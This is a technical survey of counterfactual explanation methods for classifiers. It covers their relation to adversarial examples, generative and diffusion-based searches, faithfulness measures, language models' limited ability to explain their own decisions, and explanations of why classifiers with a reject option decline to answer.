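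In *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use other criteria to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. A counterfactual has to be likely under the real data, and people have to be able to see the change. They regard most adversarial examples as unlikely inputs with inconspicuous changes. Freiesleben had already objected to distinctions of this kind because they depend on what the user wants. An attacker, for example, may well prefer a realistic image.

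Freiesleben's own first criterion is the more useful one for detectors, but it requires someone to know the right answer, which he admits is often hard to get or unavailable. For example, nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with a higher income would repay her loan. Rejected images are often easier to judge, since a person can see that an edited sign is still overexposed and that the detector shouldn't have accepted it.

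Most results of prototype-guided searches fail the second criterion, because steering the search towards a prototype usually lengthens the edit. They are therefore not counterfactuals in Freiesleben's strict sense, although he allows that they can still be useful explanations.

He also doubts that measuring distance in a network's later layers would eliminate adversarial results. Neurons in those layers can respond to unrelated things. Also, any sensible distance measure should place two images that look the same close together, so a search for the closest image would still find the adversarial one. He suspects the deeper cause is that networks haven't learned the concepts people use.

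### How similar the results are

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) measured how closely counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples. They compared Wachter and colleagues' search with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of a loss and a distance.

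The mathematics covers linear scores, f(x) = w·x + b. If the distance is the squared length of the edit, and λ is now the weight on that distance, the counterfactual search minimises

(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²,

where s is the target score. The solution is

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ).

With a target of 0, this is DeepFool's formula with an extra λ in the denominator. For the detector with weights (3, 4) and a score of −10, DeepFool gives the edit (1.2, 1.6). With λ = 1, the counterfactual search gives (1.15, 1.54), which points in the same direction and is 0.08 shorter. As λ approaches 0, this edit approaches DeepFool's.

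Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper limits on the distance between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The limit for DeepFool with a target of 0 shrinks in proportion to the input's score, so the two should be most alike for inputs near the boundary. But these limits can be very loose. In the example above, the limit is 48, while the actual distance is 0.08. Reducing λ raises the limit even though the two edits move closer together. No measured distance exceeded its limit, but that is weak evidence of similarity.

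The direct measurements say more. Pawelczyk and colleagues used data on income, bail and credit, and also compared two methods that search the representation of a generative model. One, C-CHVAE, produces counterfactuals, and the other, NAE, produces adversarial examples. For each input, they ranked the features by how the edit changed them and correlated the rankings from different methods. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings. These are the averages for a small neural network:

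| Attack | Wachter search, bail | Wachter search, income | C-CHVAE, bail | C-CHVAE, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | **0.97** | **0.93** | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | **1.00** | **0.98** |

A method's results depend more on whether it edits features directly or through a generative model than on whether its inventors meant it to explain or to attack.

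But the set-up made the methods more likely to agree. Every method used straight-line distance, so the comparison left out the weighted sum of absolute changes, which Wachter and colleagues had recommended because it gives different edits. All features could change, including those a lender would normally hold fixed. C-CHVAE and NAE shared one generative model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods solve the same problem when they share a model.

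They also didn't check whether the edited applicants deserved the better decision, which is how Freiesleben's definition distinguishes adversarial examples from other counterfactuals. Their results show that an attack can find counterfactuals on tabular data, but not that those counterfactuals are deceptive.

Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether organisations that provide counterfactuals are helping people trick the organisations' models. That depends on what the person changes. An applicant who really earns more is not tricking the model, provided that income is related to loan repayment.

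### Describing a boundary or explaining a rejection

If a search edits the overexposed speed-limit sign into an image that looks identical but that the detector accepts, the result correctly shows that the decision boundary passes very close to the original image. It is useless as an explanation of the rejection, because the sign is still overexposed and the edit doesn't visibly change the brightness. Some of Pohland and Tomlin's pixel edits satisfied their competency score in much this way.

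To explain a rejection, an edit has to change whatever made the input unacceptable. Freiesleben's criterion lets us check this by asking whether the edited input deserves to be accepted. If it doesn't, the search has found a fault in the detector without explaining what was wrong with the input.

When a detector wrongly rejects a good image, a tiny edit that gets it accepted fairly explains the rejection. But if the detector is brittle, a tiny edit is also enough to get an image with a serious defect accepted. An operator therefore can't tell from the size of the edit whether the rejection was a false alarm.

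An invisible edit doesn't help an operator decide whether to clean a camera lens, but a developer may learn a lot from it. If the shortest edits for many rejected images are all imperceptible, the detector offers little protection against someone who tampers with images. This doesn't mean that ordinary camera noise will have the same effect, because that noise is random.

Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays €5 for each item it misdelivers because its classifier misread a digit. If a few dots around a 0 make the classifier read a 5, the service would want to know before a fraudster does. Similarly, a developer needs to know about a pocket like the one Laugel and colleagues found, even though a doctor shouldn't rely on an explanation from it.

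People can also contest a decision with a counterfactual that shows the model to be unreasonable. If an applicant would have got her loan by owning two more pets, she has good grounds for complaint, even though the explanation is useless as advice. Outside auditors have to be more careful, because a developer can build a model whose counterfactuals mislead them.

A better search can only hide a fault in the model, so Altmeyer and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they search for counterfactuals and penalise the model when the finished ones differ from real examples of the target class. They treat the unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the model must learn to resist. This made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and improved resistance to adversarial attacks, which suggests that unrealistic counterfactuals and adversarial examples partly share a cause.

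For a detector already in use, the remaining option is to restrict the search to realistic inputs. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), for example, does this by passing adversarial edits through an image generator.

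## 2019–2026: realistic counterfactuals and whose knowledge they show

Since 2019, researchers have kept counterfactual searches away from invisible edits by considering only inputs that a generative model can produce, first with autoencoders and later with diffusion models. The results look much more realistic. But the generative model has its own learned knowledge of the data, so the edited input can contain details that the classifier being explained never used.

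### Searching inside an autoencoder

REVISE, a method that Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, is still a common point of comparison. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose training arranges the representations so that points between those of real examples usually decode to realistic inputs too. Like Latent-CF, it edits the representation z and decodes the result. As Altmeyer and colleagues write it, the search minimises

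loss(M(f(z))) + λ · cost(f(z)),

where f is the decoder and M is the classifier.

A realistic counterfactual can include changes that the classifier ignores. Suppose an autoencoder has learned that houses have 30 square metres of floor per bedroom. It represents each house as a single number n, which it decodes to n bedrooms and 30n square metres. A classifier calls a house expensive if it has at least 120 square metres, and ignores bedrooms. For a house with three bedrooms and 90 square metres, the search returns one with four bedrooms and 120 square metres. That house is realistic and the classifier calls it expensive, but the extra bedroom comes from the autoencoder, so a reader would wrongly conclude that bedrooms affect the classification.

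The same thing can happen with images. LAPACE, a method by Jiang and colleagues, moves an input's representation towards learned prototypes. It learned three prototypes for the digit 7, one of them with a dash through the stem. Any 5 moved all the way to that prototype gains a dash, whether or not the classifier responds to dashes. To remove the dash, Jiang and colleagues had to add a penalty for bright pixels in that part of the image.

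They also tried to tie the generative model to the classifier by training it on the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones. In all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, the classifier then assigned every decoded prototype to the intended class. However, a predicted label identifies only the class an example was given, not the features responsible.

The quality of the generative model also matters. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on data generated by their model and tested them on real data. On the two datasets with only continuous features, the accuracy of these classifiers was less than 3 percentage points below that of classifiers trained on real data. On census data, where more than half of the features are categorical, the gap was about 13 points.

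### Steering a diffusion model

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, so work on photographs moved to diffusion models. Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to images and teaching a network to predict the noise. At step t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where ε is the noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. If aₜ is 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. A network that correctly predicts the noise can recover the pixel, since (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it predicts 0.8 instead, the estimate is 0.65. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

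Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used this process to search for counterfactuals. Their method, DVCE, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original photograph up to step 100 of 200, which keeps the rough layout but loses fine detail.
2. Predict the noise and use it to estimate the clean image. The classifier gets this estimate, because nobody trained it on noisy images.
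3. Compute the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the target class fastest, and the direction that brings the estimate closer to the original photograph. Closeness is the sum of the absolute changes.
4. Scale both directions to length 1, multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.15, and shift the next denoising step by their sum.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

Because of step 4, the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers. Augustin and colleagues found no setting of an earlier diffusion method that worked for all of them.

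One study used a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that anything specific to the target class would have to come from the classifier. But with an ordinary classifier, this produced little more than adversarial examples. In one case, a photograph of a ladybird hardly changed, yet the classifier labelled the result a weevil with 99% probability.

Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, made robust to small edits by adversarial training. At each step, the method computes the direction that raises each classifier's score fastest. If the two directions are within a set angle of each other, usually 30°, it follows the robust classifier's. Otherwise, it starts from the explained classifier's direction and turns towards the robust one's by only that angle. For example, with a 30° limit, if the explained classifier's direction is (1, 0) and the robust one's is (0,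 1), the method moves along (0.87, 0.5), which still raises the explained classifier's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

With this change, the ladybird visibly turned into a weevil. DVCE's images were more realistic than those of two earlier methods, and people in a user study found the changes more meaningful.

However, the robust classifier has learned from labelled photographs what a weevil looks like, which is the kind of outside knowledge that the label-free diffusion model was meant to exclude. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that such helpers can obscure what the explained classifier contributes. They write that when the two directions differ a lot, the image depends mainly on the robust classifier. That isn't right if contributions are measured by length, because the explained classifier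 supplies the larger part of (0.87, 0.5). But the ladybird test suggests that this larger part has little visible effect, so the changes people can see may still come mostly from the robust classifier.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested DVCE's design by generating 92,400 images for seven classifiers, including one with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so anything recognisable the search added to its images would have to come from the helper or the diffusion model. In the standard set-up, 95% of the images for one accurate modern classifier reached the target class, compared with 45% for a weaker one and none for the random network. Checking validity therefore exposes a classifier that has learned nothing, but it wouldn't expose one that recognises weevils by some irrelevant detail, since a realistic weevil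 would probably have that detail too.

### Newer diffusion methods

Luu and colleagues dropped the robust helper in their method, ECED. It computes a heatmap for the original class and allows edits only where the heatmap is above a threshold. It then repeatedly redraws that region with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the region's representation. The table shows the share of images that reached the wanted class, followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their representations in a standard network (lower is better). ACE is the version of the method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that measures straight-line distance.

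| Pair of classes | ACE | DVCE | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 81%, 67.7 | 83%, 124.9 | **98.5%**, **63.1** |
| Cheetah and cougar | 95%, 74.1 | **100%**, 122.3 | **100%**, **47.0** |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 97%, 107.3 | **100%**, 163.2 | **100%**, **44.3** |

The comparison is rough because DVCE explained a different classifier from the other two. ECED's FID is also low partly because FID here compares its outputs with the original photographs, and ECED leaves most of each photograph unchanged. ECED took about 150 seconds per image, compared with 52 for DVCE.

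ECED doesn't remove outside knowledge either. Stable Diffusion receives the name of the target class as a text prompt, and it can draw a Persian cat without any help from the classifier. The classifier still influences the result, but the long fluffy fur in the edited picture is weak evidence that the classifier uses fur. Luu and colleagues checked some edited images with a second heatmap, which highlighted the changed features, but heatmaps are coarse and these were selected examples.

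*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) relies even more on the generative model. Its diffusion model, C-VCE, contains a layer that predicts named attributes such as "smiling". To make a counterfactual, the user switches an attribute and the model redraws the face to match. An external classifier's gradient determines only which regions may change.

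On photographs of celebrities, C-VCE made smaller edits than a version of DVCE that works on compressed representations, changing each colour value by an average of 0.0156 instead of 0.0227. C-VCE successfully added a smile in 97.9% of cases, slightly below the other method's 99.8%. It also ruined fewer faces, as a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images and 3.8% of the other method's.

Oueslati and colleagues then used both methods to try to add a beard to photographs of women, a combination rare in the training data. The DVCE version succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and mostly left the face as it was. They regard C-VCE's behaviour as an advantage because the result stays consistent with the data. But it is misleading as an explanation of a beard classifier, because someone who saw only C-VCE's output would not learn that a classifier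 will often report a beard on a woman's face, as the DVCE results show.

### Taking plausibility from the classifier itself

In 2023, Altmeyer and colleagues objected that a separate generative model learns what realistic data look like, which the classifier should have learned itself. Their alternative, ECCCo, searches for counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the classifier allows.

To do this, they needed to find out what a classifier has learned about a class. They defined the energy of an input as minus the classifier's raw score for the wanted class, so inputs that the classifier strongly associates with that class have low energy. Starting from random inputs, they repeatedly took a small step towards lower energy and added a little noise. The resulting inputs are samples of what the classifier treats as typical of the class. For a poorly trained image classifier, these samples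 may look like static.

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the classifier's samples of the target class, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of that class. Suppose inputs have one feature, the classifier's samples are at 8, 9 and 10, and real examples are at 4, 5 and 6. A counterfactual at 5 has an implausibility of 0.67 and an unfaithfulness of 4. A counterfactual at 8 has an implausibility of 3 and an unfaithfulness of 1. The counterfactual at 5 looks more like a real example, but the one at 8 better reflects what this classifier has learned.

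ECCCo minimises

loss(x′) + λ₁ · cost(x′) + λ₂ · energy(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′).

The first two terms are the usual ones. The energy term draws the search towards inputs that the classifier scores as typical. The last term uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to determine which labels could reasonably apply to an input. Ω is large when several labels could apply, so it discourages ambiguous results. None of the terms needs a separate generative model.

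The method's results on California house prices depended on the classifier. The two classifiers were a group of ordinary networks and a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic data as well as to classify. A variant of the method, ECCCo+, searches a compressed version of the data.

| Classifier | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
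| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | **0.58** |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | **3.69** | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | **0.59** |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo+ | **1.28** | 0.60 |

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the least plausible of the three. REVISE's were about equally plausible for both classifiers, so they didn't show that one classifier had learned the data much better than the other. ECCCo's counterfactuals did show this difference, because their implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69 with the better classifier.

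The faithfulness scores are less convincing. ECCCo has a built-in advantage because its search lowers the energy directly, and the measure gives better scores to counterfactuals near low-energy samples. On handwritten digits, the methods score almost the same. For a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues' search and 0.248 for REVISE. ECCCo also sometimes overshoots when lowering the energy. The measure needs access to the classifier's gradients.

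### Training a model to have better counterfactuals

If a faithful counterfactual looks absurd, the classifier itself needs changing. The counterfactual training of Altmeyer and colleagues does this by adding three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

loss + λ₁ · [energy(real) − energy(counterfactual)] + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · size of the energies.

In each round, the method takes some training examples, picks another class for each at random and searches for counterfactuals in that class. Minimising the λ₁ term raises the classifier's score for a real example of the class and lowers its score for a finished counterfactual, so the next search has to find a more realistic counterfactual to succeed. Once the counterfactuals resemble real examples, the two effects roughly cancel.

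The λ₂ term trains the classifier to assign unfinished counterfactuals to their original class, as long as no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

Plausibility improved most on artificial data arranged in concentric circles, when scored with a measure that compares whole sets of points. On real data, the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples fell by much less. The third column of the table shows the share of searches that reached the target class. The last column shows how the length of the edit changed when certain features had to stay fixed (age in the first four datasets, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digits).

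| Data | Change in implausibility | Validity before and after | Change in edit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | No clear change | 99%, 68% | No clear change |
| California housing | −11% | 100%, 100% | −44% |
| Credit card default | −10% | 100%, 72% | +18% |
| Consumer credit | −11% | 100%, 94% | −66% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | 100%, 100% | +35% |

Altmeyer and colleagues do not see the lower validity as a defect, because the training removes nearby but unrealistic counterfactuals and a longer search can find others. That is reasonable for a model's developer, but an applicant whose search fails gets no explanation. On two of the datasets, this would now happen to more than a quarter of people.

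The gain in robustness is clearer. Under small adversarial edits, the ordinary networks' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, while the retrained networks stayed fairly accurate. Retraining hardly changed accuracy on unedited data, except on the consumer credit data, where accuracy dropped substantially.

Altmeyer and colleagues also tried different counterfactual searches during training. ECCCo generally gave the best results, while REVISE often gave smaller improvements and was more likely to reduce plausibility. This supports the objection to separate generative models. If the autoencoder has already made a counterfactual realistic, comparing it with real data reveals little about the classifier's errors.

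Counterfactual training also worked when used only in the second half of training, so a developer may be able to repair an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The method takes more computing time than ordinary training, and its results depend a good deal on the settings.

### Editing with the classifier's own evidence

Someone auditing a finished medical classifier usually can't retrain it. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, build edits from evidence that the classifier has already responded to. In one example, a brain scan contains a tumour but the classifier labels it "no tumour", and they look for a small change that would have changed the label to "tumour".

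The preparation uses scans that the classifier does label "tumour". A tool called ReX covers different parts of each scan and records how the label changes, until it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label by itself. A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels changes the label. The search then works as follows:

1. Find the "tumour" scan closest to the scan in question, and list the brightness values of its decisive pixels.
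2. Place a small rectangle on the scan, either where those pixels were or where a clinician chooses.
3. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and ask the classifier again.
4. If the label doesn't change, take larger steps, and then try a larger rectangle.
5. Smooth the edges of a successful edit. If nothing works within the distance limit, return no answer.

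Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled healthy. The stricter version changed the label of 85% of the brain scans while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception. A diffusion method also changed labels, but with much larger edits. A generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, turned most scans into very similar pictures, which suggests that it had learned a single way to get the label "tumour".

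The method succeeded for 67% of the skin photographs within a distance of 0.48. The generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, sometimes by showing a completely different lesion.

This comparison rewards small edits, which the method is built to produce, and Kelly and colleagues don't require the edits to look like disease. If a harmless-looking patch is enough for the label "tumour", they want the auditor to know. The edit is also incomplete evidence, because the list keeps the brightness of the decisive pixels but not their arrangement, so it can't show whether the classifier responds to a tumour's shape. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased images, and Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the results useful.

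### Asking a language model to explain itself

People can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer, so that one model both makes the decision and writes the counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with seven models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates below may not hold for current models.

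Mayne and colleagues asked a model to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had its own table of 1,600 to 1,936 rows, covering every combination of values for two to four features. They asked the model about every row to map its decision boundary and find the smallest change that would alter each answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer could not influence the result.

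When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one, but it changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals, but its edits exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16% of the largest possible distance for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house expensive, it gave the largest house in the table, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tables, only 2.9% of answers made the smallest sufficient change.

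When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The share of exactly right answers rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any table.

Mayne and colleagues tested two possible causes of these failures. The first was that the decision boundary moves with the wording of the question, so they asked Llama 3.3 70B about income in 50 different ways. Of its failed counterfactuals, 91.4% failed under every wording. The second was that the models could not compare distances. The models trained to reason step by step picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time, but they did no better at writing counterfactuals.

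The most likely explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, none of the 30 chains of reasoning included an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited question, and the reasoning often described the decision as if some other model had made it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The huge houses fit this explanation, since anyone who knows that larger houses cost more could have suggested them without knowing anything about the model.

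Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. Until it does, a user can test a suggested change by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation. This test catches counterfactuals that fail, but finding the smallest one that works still requires a search.

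## 2022: explaining why a classifier declined to answer

Most of the searches described so far explain why a classifier chose one class instead of another. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to choose. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) trained a linear classifier to detect heart disease. It was right for 86% of the test patients when it had to answer every time. With a reject option, it declined to answer for 42% of the patients and was right for 96% of the rest. A doctor then has to deal with the patients it declined, and she can't learn from a bare refusal whether to repeat a blood test or call a specialist.

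In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022), Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to explain why a classifier declined to answer. They knew of no earlier work on explaining rejections, and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) still describes research on the topic as limited.

Artelt and colleagues worked with learning vector quantization (LVQ), a family of classifiers that store one or more labelled prototypes for each class and assign an input to the class of the nearest one. Training moves the prototypes so that examples lie closer to a prototype of their own class than to those of other classes. These prototypes are part of the classifier, whereas those in Van Looveren and Klaise's search usually come from a separate autoencoder. The version of LVQ they tested also learns how much weight to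 give each feature in the distance.

### Three scores for certainty

Let d₊ be the squared distance from the input to the nearest prototype p₊, and d₋ the squared distance to p₋, the nearest prototype of a different class. Artelt and colleagues consider three scores. With each one, the classifier rejects an input whose score is below a threshold θ.

The first score is relative similarity:

(d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊).

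The score is 1 if the input coincides with a prototype and 0 if the input is equally far from two classes. It also approaches 0 when the input is very far from every prototype, because the ratio of its distances to the two classes is then close to 1. A low score can therefore mean that an input is ambiguous or that it is unlike anything in the training data.

The second score is the distance to the decision boundary:

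|d₊ − d₋| / (2‖p₊ − p₋‖²).

With ordinary distances, this score is the input's distance from the boundary between the two prototypes, divided by the distance between the prototypes. It keeps growing as the input moves directly away from the boundary, so it is low for ambiguous inputs but can be high for very strange inputs.

The third score is the probability of the most probable class. LVQ doesn't produce probabilities, so Artelt and colleagues train a separate model for each pair of classes and convert its relative similarity into a probability. Write rᵢⱼ for the probability that an input belongs to class i, given that it belongs to i or j. With k classes, the probability of class i is

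1 / (Σ 1/rᵢⱼ − (k − 2)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Suppose there are three classes, and the first beats the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.9. Its overall probability is 1 / (1.25 + 1.11 − 1) ≈ 0.73. A final step rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Searching one prototype at a time

For each score r, the explanation is the solution to this problem:

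minimise ‖x′ − x‖₁, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ.

This is the strict form of the search problem, and it uses the L1 norm to keep the edits sparse. It is hard to solve exactly for LVQ, mainly because the accepted inputs form several separate regions around the prototypes. A search that takes small steps may enter one region and miss a smaller edit that leads to another.

Artelt and colleagues avoid this by choosing a target prototype p in advance. They then require x′ to be certain enough when compared with every prototype q that belongs to another class. If the condition holds for all of them, it holds for the nearest one. For relative similarity, the condition for each q becomes

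(1 − θ) · d(x′, q) − (1 + θ) · d(x′, p) ≥ 0.

Both squared distances contain the same squared term in x′. The condition adds 1 − θ times this term from the first distance and subtracts 1 + θ times it from the second, which leaves −2θ times the term. The condition therefore keeps x′ inside a ball, or a stretched ball if the features have different weights. A ball is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the overlap of several balls is convex too. In a convex region, any edit that can't be improved by a small step is also the smallest edit overall. Standard software can solve this kind of problem, called a convex quadratic program, quickly and reliably.

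For the boundary distance, the squared terms cancel completely, so each condition requires x′ to lie on one side of a flat boundary. This makes the problem a linear program, which is even faster to solve.

The method solves one optimization problem for each prototype and keeps the smallest edit. A classifier with 20 prototypes requires solving 20 problems, which a computer can do in parallel.

Class probability doesn't simplify in this way. Artelt and colleagues offer either a general-purpose search for each class, which may fail, or a convex approximation, which may miss the smallest edit. The approximation needs many more programs, 10 × 9 × 3 = 270 for ten classes with three prototypes each.

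### Two rejections on a line

Suppose each input has one feature, the two classes have prototypes at 0 and 10, and the classifier rejects inputs with a relative similarity below 0.5.

The classifier rejects inputs at 4 and −30. The input at 4 has squared distances of 16 and 36, so its score is 20 / 52 ≈ 0.385. The input at −30 has squared distances of 900 and 1,600, so its score is 700 / 2,500 = 0.28.

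With 0 as the target prototype, the edited input x′ must satisfy 0.5(x′ − 10)² − 1.5x′² ≥ 0, which simplifies to (x′ + 5)² ≤ 75. The classifier therefore accepts values from −13.66 to 3.66 for this class. By symmetry, it accepts values from 6.34 to 23.66 for the other class, but both inputs are closer to the first range.

| Input | Score | Nearest accepted value | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.385 | 3.66 | −0.34 |
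| −30 | 0.28 | −13.66 | +16.34 |

The edit moves the ambiguous input at 4 slightly away from the rival prototype at 10, and moves the remote input at −30 a long way towards both prototypes. The scores alone can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from remote ones. An input at about 4.29 is rejected as ambiguous, but it scores 0.28, the same as the input at −30.

The edits also expose a weakness in the rule. The classifier accepts an input at −13, with a score of 0.52, although that input is farther from the nearest prototype than the two prototypes are from each other. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shrinks the accepted range to between −2.98 and 1.87, but the classifier then rejects an input at 2, which is not especially ambiguous. The same threshold controls the rejection of both distant and ambiguous inputs, so the two can't be adjusted separately.

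By contrast, the boundary distance on the same line gives a score of 0.1 to the input at 4, 0.5 to the prototype at 0, and 3.5 to the input at −30. This score would therefore rate the classification of the remote input as more certain than that of the prototype itself.

*Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) extends the geometry with a formula for the ends of the accepted ball when there are two prototypes. The formula gives the same −13.66 and 3.66 for this example. If the size of an edit is its straight-line length, the nearest accepted input is the nearest point of the ball, so no search is needed.

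They also label each rejected input as borderline or an outlier. The borderline region is two cones joined at their bases, with a tip at each prototype. The shared base lies on the decision boundary and has the same radius as the accepted ball. Rejected inputs inside this region are borderline, and all others are outliers. On the line, the rejected values between 3.66 and 6.34 are borderline, while −30 is an outlier.

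Brinkrolf and colleagues tested the borderline and outlier labels on measurements of 32 steroid-related substances from 147 patients with adrenal tumours. When they blended accepted inputs from the benign and malignant classes, 76% to 82% of the blends were borderline and fewer than 0.2% were outliers. This is nearly guaranteed, because a blend lies between its two source inputs. Their test with random noise is more informative. Moderate noise in five features made 11% of inputs borderline and 6% outliers, while noise five times as strong made 7% borderline and 61% outliers.

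A doctor can use a label of this kind to decide whether to suspect a measurement error. The edit also shows which measurements would have to change, and by how much.

### Testing the edits against a known cause

Artelt and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, which cover 178 chemically analysed wines, 569 breast tumours, 118 patients assessed for liver fibrosis, and more than 50,000 pregnancies screened for chromosomal abnormalities such as trisomy 21.

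The true cause of a rejection is usually unknown, so the researchers created rejections with a known cause. They added noise to a random 30% of the features and kept the inputs that the classifier had accepted before the noise but rejected afterwards. They then measured recall, the share of the noisy features that each edit changed. They also counted how many features the edits changed in total.

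The table gives the average number of features changed, followed by recall.

| Data | Features | Relative similarity | Boundary distance | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 5.7, 100% | 2.8, 72% | 12.7, 100% |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 12.7, 99% | 4.2, 45% | 26.0, 100% |
| Pregnancy screening | 18 | 4.4, 98% | 2.1, 63% | 12.6, 94% |
| Liver fibrosis | 12 | 4.1, 96% | 1.9, 62% | 11.5, 75% |

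For comparison, the nearest training example that the classifier accepted also served as a counterfactual. On the breast tumour data, this example differed from the rejected input in all 30 features and had a recall of 100%. The sparsest edits, those for the boundary distance, changed about four features and had a recall of 45%.

But recall alone favours edits that change every feature. If 30% of 30 features are noisy, an edit that changes all 30 has 100% recall without identifying the nine noisy ones, and its other 21 changes are irrelevant. An edit that changes only four features can reach at most 44% recall, even if all four are noisy. A fairer test would also report precision, the share of changed features that were noisy. For the nearest training example, precision is 30%, the same as random guessing. Artelt and colleagues don't report precision for their own edits.

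Precision can't be calculated from the table either, because recall and sparsity weren't measured on the same edits. On the pregnancy data, a recall of 98% means the edits changed almost all of the five or so noisy features, which requires more than the 4.4 changes in the sparsity measurement.

Even a perfect search for the smallest edit would miss some causes of rejection. Take the earlier detector that accepts an input when 3a + 4b ≥ 10. An input at (2, 1.5) scores 12 and passes. Noise then lowers both features by 1, giving (1, 0.5) and a score of 5, so the detector rejects it. Because b has the larger weight, the smallest L1 edit raises b by 1.25 and leaves a alone. The edit gets the input accepted, but it changes only one of the two faulty values and raises that one above its true level. An engineer who relied on it would repair one sensor and leave the other broken.

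The preprint attributes the missed causes to the search for sparse edits. In the published version, Artelt and colleagues add that features may be correlated, so changing one can substitute for changing another. They suggest that minimising the squared length of the edit might give more stable results, though the edits would be harder to read.

Relative similarity did better. Its recall was at least 96% on every dataset, and in the separate measurement its edits changed fewer than half of the features. The edits for class probability were hardly sparse, and the general-purpose search for that score found an accepted input in only about 40% of cases on the pregnancy and fibrosis data.

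The test covers only rejections caused by noise. Some patients have accurate measurements that lie between healthy and ill, so there is no faulty feature to find.

### Using a simple model as a stand-in

The programs above work only for LVQ. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, proposed a method for any classifier and any reject option. Their example is an email filter that passes messages to a person when it can't tell whether they are malicious. The method needs only the filter's outputs:

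1. Create a fixed number of new inputs close to the rejected one.
2. Record which of them the system rejects.
3. Fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict these rejections.
4. Report the features that matter most in the tree, or search for the smallest edit that makes the tree predict acceptance.

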